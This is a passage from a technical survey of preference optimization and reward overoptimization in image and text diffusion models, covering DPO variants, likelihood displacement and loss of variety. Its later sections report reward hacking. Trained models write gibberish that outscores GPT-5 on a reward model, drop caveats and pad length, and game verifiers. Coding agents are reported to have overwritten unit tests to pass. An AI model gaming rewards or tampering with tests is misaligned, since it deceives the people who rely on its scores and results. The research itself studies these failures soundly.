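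$$M = \beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l)}\right],$$

and the loss for the pair is $\log(1 + e^{-M})$. Before training, $M = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Training raises $M$, the margin, on a fixed set of pairs and never has to sample new outputs.

A diffusion model can't compute these log-probabilities, so Diffusion-DPO, the standard version for images, uses denoising errors. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, set out the substitution. Add noise $\varepsilon$ to an image to get $z_t$, let both models predict that noise, and compare their errors:

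$$\Delta(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat\varepsilon_\theta(z_t) - \varepsilon\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_t) - \varepsilon\|^2.$$

Each denoising step is Gaussian, so its log-ratio is $-\Delta$ up to a scale factor. Absorbing that factor into $\beta$ gives the margin $M = -\beta\,[\Delta(x^w) - \Delta(x^l)]$. Training therefore pushes the model to denoise preferred images better than the reference does and rejected images worse.

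### The reward model that remains

DPO fits an implicit reward, $\beta \log (p_\theta/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$, to the same human choices that would otherwise train a separate reward model, so it can learn the same biases, such as favouring vivid colour.

Training on fixed preference pairs offers some protection, because the model never searches for new outputs that score higher than they should. But as the model changes, it starts to produce new outputs, and nobody judges these to correct the implicit reward.

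The fit also has no natural stopping point when each pair has only one vote. Suppose three in four people prefer one image to another. With many votes on this pair, the loss is lowest at $M = \log 3 \approx 1.1$, where the model predicts a 75% preference. If the pair has a single vote, the loss keeps falling as $M$ grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but on such data the penalty doesn't limit how far the model moves. In practice, early stopping or opposite votes on similar pairs limit the movement.

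This problem is worst for pairs that are nearly ties, because DPO treats a slight preference like a clear one. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) tested three ways of choosing pairs by the difference in their reward scores. Training on pairs with the largest difference was faster and gave better final results, while training on pairs with the smallest difference improved the model slowly.

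The implicit reward can also be inaccurate. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the implicit reward of a Diffusion-DPO model ranked pairs correctly only 48% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Changes to how the model explores and how it weights noise levels raised this accuracy to 60%, and the average win rate of its images rose from about 69% to 79%.

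### How the loss can fall while the preferred output becomes rarer

The loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so very different models can have the same loss. In this example, the reference model produces the preferred and the rejected output 10% of the time each, and $\beta = 1$:

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | All other outputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
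| Intended result | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.095 |
| Displacement | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.945 | 0.095 |

In the second row, the preferred output's probability doubles and the rejected output's falls to a fifth, so $M = \log(2/0.2) = \log 10$. In the third row, the preferred output's probability halves and the rejected output's falls to a twentieth, so the margin is the same, $M = \log(0.5/0.05) = \log 10$. The probability that both outputs lose in the third row goes to outputs that nobody compared.

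*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) named this likelihood displacement, in which preferred responses become less likely while the loss falls steadily. The paper observed it in autoregressive models, even when they were trained on one prompt with single-token answers. When the preferred and rejected tokens were similar in meaning, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the preferred one. A model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" might then say "Yes" more often. Displacement can be harmless, for instance if the probability moves to an equally good answer with different wording.

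Displacement also occurs on examples not seen in training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected responses dropped sharply on test data, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a general tendency for DPO to push both likelihoods towards zero.

One proposed cause of displacement is interference between pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one update on a single pair worked as intended, but when there were many pairs, the update for one also affected similar responses in others. The single-prompt result above shows that displacement can occur without this interference. The two findings are compatible because the effect of a single update is weak evidence of what happens over a whole training run.

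### What happened in image models

Fu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices between images. With Diffusion-DPO, the margin between preferred and rejected images grew as intended, but the denoising error rose for both. In longer runs, HPS and PickScore rose early and then levelled off or fell, and the images developed oversaturated colours and texture artifacts.

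This fits the definition of overoptimization, with the implicit reward gap in place of a reward score. The fall in PickScore is especially informative because PickScore learned from Pick-a-Pic choices too, so the images got worse even by a measure built from the same kind of data. (A higher denoising error lowers a bound on an image's likelihood, so it doesn't strictly prove that preferred images became less likely.)

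Fu and colleagues explain the damage by how the two gradients interact. Let $g^w$ and $g^l$ be the gradients of the preferred and rejected errors. A small update that lowers the first error and raises the second with weight $\lambda$ changes the preferred error in proportion to

$$-\big(\|g^w\|^2 - \lambda\, g^w \!\cdot g^l\big).$$

If $\|g^w\|^2 = 1$ and $g^w \cdot g^l = 1.5$, then at $\lambda = 1$ the preferred error goes up. Keeping $\lambda$ below $1/1.5 \approx 0.67$ prevents this. Their safeguard therefore sets

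$$\lambda = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\|g^w\|^2}{g^w \cdot g^l},$$

limited to at most 1, and uses $\lambda = 1$ when the gradients don't conflict. They compute the gradients at the network's output, which adds almost no time. For Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 they chose $\mu = 0.9$, so in the example $\lambda$ would be 0.067 and the rejected image would hardly count.

| Training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore | HPS | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
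|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.209 | 0.270 | 5.49 | −0.05 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.217 | 0.284 | 5.79 | 0.66 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.213 | 0.274 | 5.66 | 0.17 |
| DPOP | 0.214 | 0.278 | 5.71 | 0.37 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 0.217 | 0.283 | 5.87 | 0.62 |

DPOP, an earlier remedy developed for language models, also protects the preferred output but helped less. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate images instead of comparing them, beat plain Diffusion-DPO on every score and roughly matched the safeguarded version. Much of the safeguard's benefit here may therefore come from making DPO more like imitation. Consistent with this, giving the rejected images a small fixed weight produced about two thirds of the safeguard's improvement over Diffusion-DPO in PickScore and HPS.

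Imitation isn't always enough, though. On the stronger SDXL model, supervised fine-tuning lowered all five scores that Fu and colleagues tracked, while safeguarded DPO raised them all, though it barely raised the aesthetic score. These are automatic scores, and the safeguard's guarantee covers only the denoising error of preferred images, and only for small updates. The safeguard does not correct for preferred images that are themselves too colourful.

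Another remedy is to choose the pairs more carefully. *VIBE* (2026), which trains an image editor with Diffusion-DPO, keeps a pair only if the preferred image scores higher on both instruction following and aesthetic quality. Ranking images by a weighted sum of the two scores could let an attractive image win even if it ignored the instruction, and the editor would then learn to sacrifice instruction following for appearance.

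There is much less evidence about variety. Fu and colleagues' scores rate each image separately, so they can't show whether images became more alike. Chen and colleagues measured preference mode collapse, but after training on a reward score rather than on preference pairs. DPO may look safer partly because it changes the model less. In Xue and colleagues' comparison, it barely raised HPS, and *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* also describes only subtle changes after Diffusion-DPO.

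### Controlling the noise in LLaDA 1.5

Zhu, Wang and colleagues applied DPO to a large text diffusion model in *LLaDA 1.5* (2025), using about 350,000 preference pairs. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), replaces each log-probability in $M$ with an ELBO estimate. Each pair requires four estimates because the trained model and the reference model each evaluate both answers.

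Noise in these estimates does less damage than in GRPO, where it can multiply an answer's weight hundreds of times. In DPO, a pair's weight in the update is proportional to $1/(1 + e^{M})$, which never exceeds 1. But noise still distorts training. At $M = 2$, the weight should be 0.12. If the estimate is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the weight is 0.50 or 0.02, which averages 0.26. Pairs the model already ranks correctly then affect the update about twice as strongly as they should.

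VRPO reduces the noise in three ways, which Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, also adopt. It draws more random maskings, spreads them over as many masking ratios as possible, and uses the same maskings for the trained and reference models. The benefit of spreading follows from splitting the variance of an ELBO estimate. With $n_t$ masking ratios and $n_y$ maskings at each ratio,

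$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{V_{\mathrm{ratio}}}{n_t} + \frac{V_{\mathrm{mask}}}{n_t\, n_y},$$

where $V_{\mathrm{ratio}}$ comes from the choice of ratio and $V_{\mathrm{mask}}$ from which tokens the mask hides. The computation depends on the product $n_t n_y$, so for a given budget it is best to draw a new ratio every time.

Suppose $V_{\mathrm{ratio}} = 4$, $V_{\mathrm{mask}} = 8$ and the budget is eight maskings. Each model's estimate has a variance of $4 + 1 = 5$ with one ratio and $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$ with eight. The loss uses the difference between the two models' estimates, which with eight ratios would have a variance of 3 if their errors were independent. If both models are given the same masked text and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance is $3 - 2 \times 0.9 \times 1.5 = 0.3$. In this example, using eight ratios and the same masked text for both models cuts the variance of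 the difference from 10 to 0.3 without any extra passes through the network.

LLaDA 1.5 gained 4.7 points over its predecessor on GSM8K and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult user questions. Ma and colleagues list smaller gains on the coding tests HumanEval (49.4 to 52.4) and MBPP (41.0 to 42.8). They also collect outside evaluations, which show gains of 5.5 points on Countdown and 3.5 on Sudoku but a fall on MATH500 from 36.2 to 35.8.

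The GSM8K gain is easier to interpret than the Arena-Hard gain. GSM8K checks the final answer, so a longer or more polished response earns nothing by itself. Arena-Hard has no length-controlled score, as *AdaDPO* (2026) points out, so it can't fully separate better answers from longer ones. In one comparison of autoregressive models, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that a DPO model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote about 200 characters more per answer than a model trained on a different preference signal. Longer answers could also account for part of LLaDA 1.5's 4.3-point gain on Arena-Hard.

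Researchers have also used preference pairs to train larger models. Bie and colleagues trained LLaDA2.0 on 1.5 million pairs covering general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. They computed the ELBO block by block, to match how the model generates text, and set $\beta$ to 0.1.

### Learning from separate good and bad answers

Users often rate a single answer, which gives a label but no pair. Jindal and colleagues adapted KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), a method for such labels that borrows from a psychological theory of gains and losses. Let $\hat r_i$ be the trained model's ELBO for answer $i$ minus the reference model's, and let $s_i$ be $+1$ for a good answer and $-1$ for a bad one. The loss for the answer is

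$$\frac{\lambda_i}{1 + e^{\,\beta s_i(\hat r_i - \hat b)}},$$

where $\hat b$ is the average of $\hat r$ over the batch and $\lambda_i$ balances the two kinds of label. Each example takes about half the memory of a DPO pair.

The original KTO uses the KL from the reference model in place of $\hat b$. Estimating the KL takes too much compute here, and in Jindal and colleagues' tests the batch average raised the win rate by 5 to 9 points over having no baseline. But the batch average may make displacement easier. The KL is never negative, so in the original version a good answer has to become more likely than under the reference model to score well. With the batch average, the loss depends only on how far each answer is from the average, so a good answer at $+2$ and a bad one at $-2$ give the same loss as a good answer at $-3$ and a bad one at $-7$. Whether the batch average leads to displacement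 in training is an open question.

Jindal and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct on two datasets and had a language model compare its answers with the original model's. These are the win rates against the original:

| Answers | kto-mix-14k | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on separate labels | 65.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 57.2% | 60.3% |
| The dataset's good answers | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| The dataset's bad answers | 47.3% | 40.0% |

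LLaDA 1.5 was trained on different data, so this isn't a fair test of preference pairs against separate labels. A second judge gave similar results, but both judges are OpenAI models and could share a bias toward long answers. The model trained on UltraFeedback also improved on GSM8K, from 79.5% to 82.8%, but dropped on HellaSwag, from 78.0% to 77.3%.

Jindal and colleagues found that removing good answers from the training data hurt much more than removing bad ones. Most of the benefit apparently comes from the good examples, which resembles the result on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where supervised fine-tuning performed strongly.

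### Length, variety and displacement in text

As of August 2026, Ma and colleagues' list of reward-training methods for text diffusion had only two entries under human preferences, LLaDA 1.5 and Jindal and colleagues' method. Jindal and colleagues don't report answer length, variety or likelihood displacement. They also generated text at temperature 0, which gives one answer per prompt, so their evaluation couldn't have detected a loss of variety. The gains reported for LLaDA 1.5 are in accuracy and judged win rate, which don't measure length, variety or displacement either.

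Good benchmark results are therefore weak evidence that pair training is safe for text diffusion. Displacement is the most likely of the three problems, because it has appeared in autoregressive language models and, as a rising denoising error, in image diffusion models. The loss for text diffusion has the same form. Developers could check for displacement with almost no extra computation, since training already computes the ELBO of each preferred answer under both models.

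High win rates can also hide worse performance on other measures. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), which trained autoregressive models, DPO with a very small $\beta$ had the highest win rate but scored 1.5% lower on general benchmarks than the paper's own method.

The closest measurement of variety comes from DNA. *Discrete Diffusion Trajectory Alignment via Stepwise Decomposition* (2025) trained a masked diffusion model to write DNA sequences that activate genes in liver cells. A held-out network predicted the activity, and a separate check estimated how many sequences would lie in accessible DNA, which usually accompanies activity:

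| Method | Predicted activity | Accessible | Entropy (variety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.17 | 1.5% | 390 |
| D2-DPO (pairs) | 2.97 | 35.6% | 362 |
| VRPO (pairs) | 4.60 | 15.8% | 289 |
| The paper's method (numerical rewards) | 6.30 | 94.8% | 365 |

VRPO raised predicted activity more than D2-DPO, another version of DPO for discrete diffusion, but it reduced entropy by a quarter and did worse on accessibility. This looks like mild overoptimization, in which predicted activity improved more than the sequences did. The paper's own method avoided most of this decline while reaching higher predicted activity, possibly because it learns from the size of each reward and not just from which sequence was preferred.

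In the same paper's protein experiment, by contrast, entropy went from 35.2 to 39.1 with VRPO, well within the variation between runs. VRPO can therefore reduce variety in a masked diffusion model but doesn't always do so. The DNA result may also not carry over to text models, which choose among many thousands of tokens rather than four letters.

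## Will text diffusion models exploit learned reward models?

Text diffusion models will probably exploit learned reward models, and researchers have already observed one case. A masked diffusion model trained only on a sentiment score began writing repetitive reviews that rarely ended. Most other predictions are inferences from diffusion models of DNA and proteins or from autoregressive language models. The inferences about flaws in the rewards are the safest, because a reward model gives a text the same score no matter what kind of model wrote it.

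### Sending a reward's gradient through discrete tokens

*Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (Wang, Uehara et al., 2024) adapts direct backpropagation from image models to masked diffusion. Its method, DRAKES, has to work around a zero gradient, because the sampler picks a single token and a slight change in the network's probabilities usually doesn't change which one it picks.

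DRAKES uses the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which starts from an exact way to sample a token. For each token $v$ with probability $\pi_v$, draw a random number $g_v$ from the Gumbel distribution, add it to $\log \pi_v$, and pick the token with the largest sum. The relaxation replaces this choice with a set of weights:

$$w_v = \frac{e^{(\log \pi_v + g_v)/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{(\log \pi_u + g_u)/\tau}}.$$

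Suppose a model gives the DNA letters A, C, G and T probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the random numbers are 0.1, 1.3, −0.4 and 0.6. C has the largest sum of log probability and random number, so exact sampling would pick C. At a temperature of $\tau = 1$, the relaxed result is a blend of 34% A, 46% C, 8% G and 11% T. At $\tau = 0.1$, it is 94% C and 6% A. These weights change smoothly with the network's probabilities, so the reward's gradient can flow back through them.

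A blend of letters isn't a real sequence, and the reward network was trained only on real sequences. Wang and colleagues therefore also used a straight-through version, which scores the real letters after the last step and uses the blend only to compute the gradient, and this improved the results. The KL penalty in DRAKES compares the trained model with the reference model throughout sampling. With this penalty, the optimal model is again the reference model reweighted exponentially by reward.

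### DNA and proteins with and without the KL penalty

For DNA, Wang and colleagues used the same task as in the VRPO comparison, rewarding 200-letter sequences for their predicted activity in liver cells. They split about 700,000 measured sequences by chromosome and trained a predictor on each half, using one as the reward and the other as a held-out reward. A separate classifier again estimated whether each sequence would lie in accessible DNA.

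| Model | Held-out activity | Accessible | Similarity to active natural DNA | Log-likelihood under the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.06 | −261 |
| DRAKES without KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 0.31 | −281 |
| DRAKES with KL penalty | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.89 | −264 |

The similarity column compares how often each three-letter string occurs in the generated sequences and in the most active natural ones. Without the penalty, the activity predicted by the held-out predictor was higher, but the sequences were less often accessible and much less natural, so the held-out predictor failed to detect the overoptimization. Wang and colleagues explain that different chromosomes contain similar regions, so splitting the data by chromosome didn't make the two predictors independent enough.

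The unpenalized model still raised accessibility from the original model's 1.5% to 82.5%. But the log-likelihood of its sequences under the reference model fell from −261 to −281, which suggests they had become less natural. The penalized model's fell only to −264.

The protein experiment had a worse outcome. The model had to write a sequence of amino acids that would fold into a given shape, and the reward was the protein's predicted stability. Wang and colleagues then checked the shape with ESMFold, a program that predicts a protein's structure.

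| Model | Training reward | Held-out stability | Correct shape | Stable and correct shape | Entropy (variety) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.16 | −0.54 | 90.9% | 34.4% | 34.7 |
| DRAKES without KL penalty | 0.83 | 1.11 | 34.1% | 34.1% | 25.7 |
| DRAKES with KL penalty | 0.70 | 1.10 | 91.8% | 78.6% | 33.3 |

Without the penalty, the held-out predictor rated every sequence as stable, but about two thirds no longer folded into the requested shape. The share of sequences that were both stable and correctly folded was the same after training as before. The higher training reward also came with almost no increase in stability on the held-out predictor. These checks are all computer predictions, and Wang and colleagues left laboratory tests for future work.

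DRAKES is strong evidence that masked diffusion models can overoptimize a learned reward, but it is weaker evidence about text because these rewards predict laboratory measurements instead of human judgements. Wang and colleagues also ran a small text experiment, in which a masked model with 130 million parameters wrote 20 tokens at a time and was rewarded for avoiding toxic language. The average score rose from 7.0 to 10.0, but they didn't report a run without the penalty or a score from a second evaluator, so the experiment can't show whether the text got worse.

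### Reward hacking observed in text diffusion

Gromadskii, Li and colleagues (2026) report this kind of exploitation directly in *IDRF*. They fine-tuned masked diffusion models with rewards for DNA activity, image attributes and review sentiment. When they used the reward alone, the reviews degenerated into repetition and rarely included an end-of-text marker, the DNA lacked accessibility, and the images became blurred.

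Filling in many tokens at once does not by itself explain the repetition. These models generated text in only 32 steps, but the version with Gromadskii and colleagues' penalty used the same number and avoided the problem. The penalty compares how well the reference model and a helper network predict hidden tokens in the trained model's output. The helper is trained on that output. It is necessary because repetitive text is easy to predict, so the reference model could predict it well too.

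The training used policy gradients on real tokens, so a text diffusion model can hack a reward without relaxed tokens or access to the reward's gradient. The Flow-GRPO runs on GenEval showed that image models can also hack a reward without access to its gradient.

An autoregressive model failed in almost the same way. *Manifold Percolation* (2025) describes TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, trained on film reviews with a sentiment reward. By step 300, it was writing meaningless repetition and earning a higher reward than a regularized version that still wrote coherent reviews. Both failures probably happened because a sentiment score doesn't measure whether a review says anything new.

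Other direct reports may be lacking partly because a good evaluator is hard to find. *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion through Iterative Refinement* (2025) steers text diffusion towards fluent text with GPT-2 Small, then checks fluency with the larger GPT-2 XL. This is better than using the same model twice, but both models measure how predictable the text is, so both could give repetitive text good scores.

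### Longer answers for a higher score

A sentiment classifier is a narrow reward, so better reward models might prevent such failures. Much of the evidence on this concerns one model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used it to train two autoregressive models with GRPO. On Arena-Hard, Qwen3-8B's average answer doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and its judged score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. On AlpacaEval, another chat test, the smaller Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, but its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

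Some of the extra length might have made the answers more helpful, but Li and colleagues' own method suggests that it wasn't needed. It multiplies the reward $R$ of an answer of length $\ell$ by a factor that depends on the group's average length $\bar\ell$:

$$\hat R = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}.$$

At the paper's setting of $\alpha = 0.33$, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. A short but bad answer gains little because its reward is already low. Subtracting a length penalty instead would let the model raise its score just by writing less. With the multiplied reward, Qwen3-8B scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard with an average of 1,178 tokens.

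Testing the reward model beforehand might not have predicted this growth. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the Skywork one, by comparing short and long versions of correct mathematics answers with incorrect answers. An older model favoured the long versions. Several newer ones penalized them, apparently because their developers had chosen training data to remove the bias towards length. Yet training with the Skywork model doubled the length of answers to chat prompts. The two experiments used different kinds of prompt, and a reward model that penalizes length in one setting may encourage it in another.

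Language models used as judges have similar weaknesses. *RLAR* (2026) reports that models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote answers about 30% longer than models trained partly on rules. In the same paper, Qwen3-8B scored zero on GSM8K after training on each of three learned reward models. The trained models had put every answer in the format of a different mathematics test instead of the format the instructions asked for. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the models' arithmetic, but they show that the rewards failed to enforce an explicit instruction.

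### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for high-scoring text outside ordinary language. They trained a language model with GRPO, using a fixed random table to replace each of its tokens with another before the Skywork model scored the text. Training used only these scores, with no KL penalty.

| Text | Average score | Scores above GPT-5's answer |
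|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Scrambled text before training | −18.2 | 1.1% |
| Scrambled text after training | 43.8 | 100% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, and the winning answer consisted of programming terms and fragments of several languages. Reinforcement learning had found particular patterns that the reward model overrates. The reward model doesn't favour strange text in general, since random tokens scored badly.

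A second version of the attack, which scrambled the text by decoding one model's token IDs with another model's vocabulary, depended on length. The first 1,792 tokens of each answer scored about 7 on average, but the full 2,048 tokens scored more than 30. A cap on length might block this exploit, though a new search under the cap could find a shorter one.

A text diffusion model that produced the same strings would get the same scores. Ordinary training is less certain to produce such a model, because it starts from normal language and usually includes a KL penalty. If the trained model gave each of 2,048 gibberish tokens a log-probability 5 higher than the reference model does, the KL would be about 10,000. Gibberish scores 26 points more than GPT-5's answers, so a penalty with $\beta$ above about 0.003 would cancel the gain. Pure gibberish is therefore unlikely unless the penalty is very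 weak.

Milder versions occur without an attack. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes story-writing models that learned from a self-verification signal and inserted stray non-English tokens into otherwise readable stories. Repetition also rose in one of the paper's baselines, from 11.5 to 13.6 on the paper's scale. Both experiments used autoregressive models, so we can only infer that text diffusion models would pick up such fragments too.

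### Wrong answers of normal length

Some flaws don't depend on length or strange tokens. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents RewardHackBench, which contains 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a similar-looking "hacked" one with a specific fault. For 784 of the pairs, two lawyers prepared questions and good answers about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce one fault, such as a fake authority, a missing step in the reasoning or a deleted caveat, while keeping the length almost the same.

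Eight reward models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs. Their accuracy on single faults was sometimes far lower. When the hacked answer had lost its caveats, one model with 3 billion parameters scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time, and another with 8 billion only 40%. Larger models were not always more accurate. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, averaged 79.9%, while one with 3 billion averaged 82.8%.

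Fein and colleagues found a related bias against uncertainty. When they added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at picking those answers fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models tended to score a confident wrong answer above a hedged one.

A text diffusion model trained on such a reward would probably learn to leave out caveats and sound more certain. This prediction is inferred from fixed pairs of answers, not observed in training. GPT-5-mini produced the faults on request, and a model in training might not discover the same ones. But dropping a caveat is a small change that ordinary models already make sometimes, so a model should learn it much more easily than it would learn to write gibberish.

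### Fixing one bias can strengthen another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when developers correct only the length bias. They used GRPO to train the autoregressive Llama-3.2-3B on the Skywork reward minus $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens. With $\lambda$ at 4 or 8, answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of open factual questions. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

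Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their account, the optimizer can no longer raise the score with length, so it relies more on other features that the reward model overrates. A simpler possible explanation is that the penalty is strong enough to push out caveats and useful reasoning because they take up space. At $\lambda = 8$, cutting 200 tokens is worth 16 points, nearly as much as the average score of GPT-5's answers in Zhang and colleagues' test. Under either explanation, a developer who tracked only length would miss that the answers got worse on another measure.

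The paper proves that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because training changes which answers the model writes, and new biases may appear only in the answers it writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. They recommend measuring length, confidence and flattery in the outputs of models optimized on the corrected reward. The proof also applies to text diffusion, because it depends on the distribution of finished answers and not on how the model samples them. The shift from length to confidence is still only an inference for text diffusion.

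### What a fixed canvas changes

Some text diffusion models fill a canvas of fixed length, which limits how long an answer can get. A model with a 256-token canvas cannot write 2,343 tokens, whatever the reward. It can still fill more of the canvas by delaying or omitting the end marker. Gromadskii and colleagues observed this in their sentiment experiment, although their reward may have favoured repeated positive or negative words rather than length itself.

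A fixed canvas also resembles a strict length limit, so it might encourage bias substitution. If a longer answer would score higher but doesn't fit, the model can still raise its score in other ways, such as sounding more confident or dropping caveats. No published experiment appears to have tested this in text diffusion.

Models that keep adding blocks have no such limit, so the length exploit should return, though this is also an inference. With blocks of 256 tokens, growth like Qwen3-8B's would take a response from 5 blocks to 10.

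The order of generation might also affect how a model learns the exploit. After each token, an autoregressive model either continues or stops. A masked model can place an end marker before filling in the text that precedes it, so it may fix the length of an answer early in sampling. Training might then change the length by altering a few early predictions, but this is speculative.

### Do discrete tokens protect a text model?

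Changes that a person would hardly notice can raise an image's reward substantially. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the reward's slope with respect to each value averages 0.0001 in size. Changing each of the 786,432 values in a 512 × 512 image by 0.01 in the right direction would then raise the score by about 0.8, if the slopes stayed constant. Kim and Sim designed their remedy for image models around this kind of sensitivity.

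Finished text has no equivalent of an imperceptible pixel change, because the smallest possible edit replaces a whole token. This suggests that exploits in text diffusion will leave visible traces, such as repetition, odd words or missing caveats. But visible traces don't prevent exploits during training, when no one reads most of the samples. A reader may also overlook a missing caveat if they don't know the answer should have included it.

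Relaxed tokens could make small changes possible again. A reward network that scores a blend of 46% C and 34% A will respond to a change of one percentage point, so a model could learn blends that the network overrates. The extra reward may disappear when the sampler outputs real tokens, and the training score would then overstate the score of the finished text. The straight-through version avoids this problem by scoring real tokens during training, though its gradient is still an approximation. Wang and colleagues found that it worked better, which suggests that their reward network was less reliable on blends.

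Continuous text diffusion models denoise embeddings, so the question applies to them as well. If the reward model scores only the finished text, most tiny changes to the embeddings disappear when the final tokens are chosen. If developers backpropagate a reward into the embeddings, exploits like those in images become possible. Language reward models usually have their own vocabularies and embeddings, which makes backpropagation harder to set up than for images. These predictions about relaxed and continuous language models are inferences because the DNA and protein results don't separate errors on blended sequences from errors on real ones.

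### How much do verifiable rewards help?

Verifiable rewards replace a learned reward model's scores with a check, so gibberish and flattery shouldn't be rewarded unless they pass it. But training can still degrade any quality of the answer that the check doesn't measure. In image diffusion, Liang and colleagues found that reward hacking was especially pronounced with verifiable rewards and sometimes appeared very early in training.

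Answers can also get longer under a verifiable reward, even though the reward doesn't depend on length, but this does not always happen. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter autoregressive model on mathematics with ordinary GRPO, its answers on MATH500 grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens while its accuracy stayed at 92.1%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, its answers got shorter and its accuracy rose.

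A model can also pass a check without doing the intended task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies how language models infer general rules from examples. Models trained on verifiable rewards exploited assumptions built into the checker about correct answers and avoided the intended reasoning. For instance, a checker that only tests whether a rule covers the right examples could also accept a list of those examples. It would accept the same list from a text diffusion model, so it is reasonable to infer that these models could learn the same exploit.

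The risk is greater when a model can act on its environment. The survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues distinguishes exploits of surface features, such as length, from exploits of the environment, such as rewriting the tests that determine the reward. A model that only writes an answer can't access those tests. LLaDA2.2-flash was trained on tasks with tools, so it might have had access if its training environment didn't protect the tests. Autoregressive coding agents have already overwritten unit tests to get passing scores, but that text diffusion models might do the same is still an inference.

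## Will text diffusion models lose variety?

Text diffusion models will probably lose variety under reward training, but nobody seems to have measured this directly yet. The proof that reward training makes an image model converge to one output doesn't depend on the output being an image, and autoregressive language models lose variety too. Parallel generation is another reason to expect a loss, because a model that fills in many tokens at once makes fewer mistakes when its prediction for each token is nearly certain. DiffusionGemma's developers deliberately lowered the model's uncertainty to make it faster.

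### DiffusionGemma's second training stage

DiffusionGemma's first training stage taught the converted Gemma 4 to denoise blocks of 256 tokens. After this stage, the model wrote well only with many denoising steps. The second stage, sampler distillation and reinforcement learning (SD-RL), uses a single objective to improve both quality and speed. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the current model acts as its own teacher, writing answers with a generous limit on steps. Each update raises the reward and trains the model to reach the same quality in fewer steps. The prompts cover helpfulness, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

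Entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of a token, links the two goals. At each step, the sampler accepts tokens in order of entropy, starting with the most certain, up to a total of 0.1 nats. It replaces the rest with random tokens and predicts them again. It stops early if the average entropy in the block is at most 0.005 and the most likely tokens haven't changed since the previous step. Lower entropy therefore lets the sampler accept more tokens per step and finish in fewer steps.

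SD-RL steadily lowered the model's entropy. As entropy fell, the teacher stopped earlier, so the model learned from shorter and shorter denoising runs. The developers found it worthwhile to continue training after the reward levelled off, because entropy kept falling and the model kept getting faster. The extra training brings no more reward and risks making the answers more alike.

The average score on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench-v6 (programming problems) rose by 10 points, and the number of tokens per pass through the network rose from 5 to nearly 20. The answers also became nearly half as long, whereas reward training often makes autoregressive models write more. The developers consider the shorter answers a benefit but also a limitation, because the model loses whatever longer reasoning would have added.

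The model also became specialized in short runs. Before SD-RL, its scores kept improving up to 192 steps, but afterwards they improved little beyond 48. The report only compares the model before and after the whole stage, so it can't show how much of the fall in entropy came from the reward and how much from the distillation.

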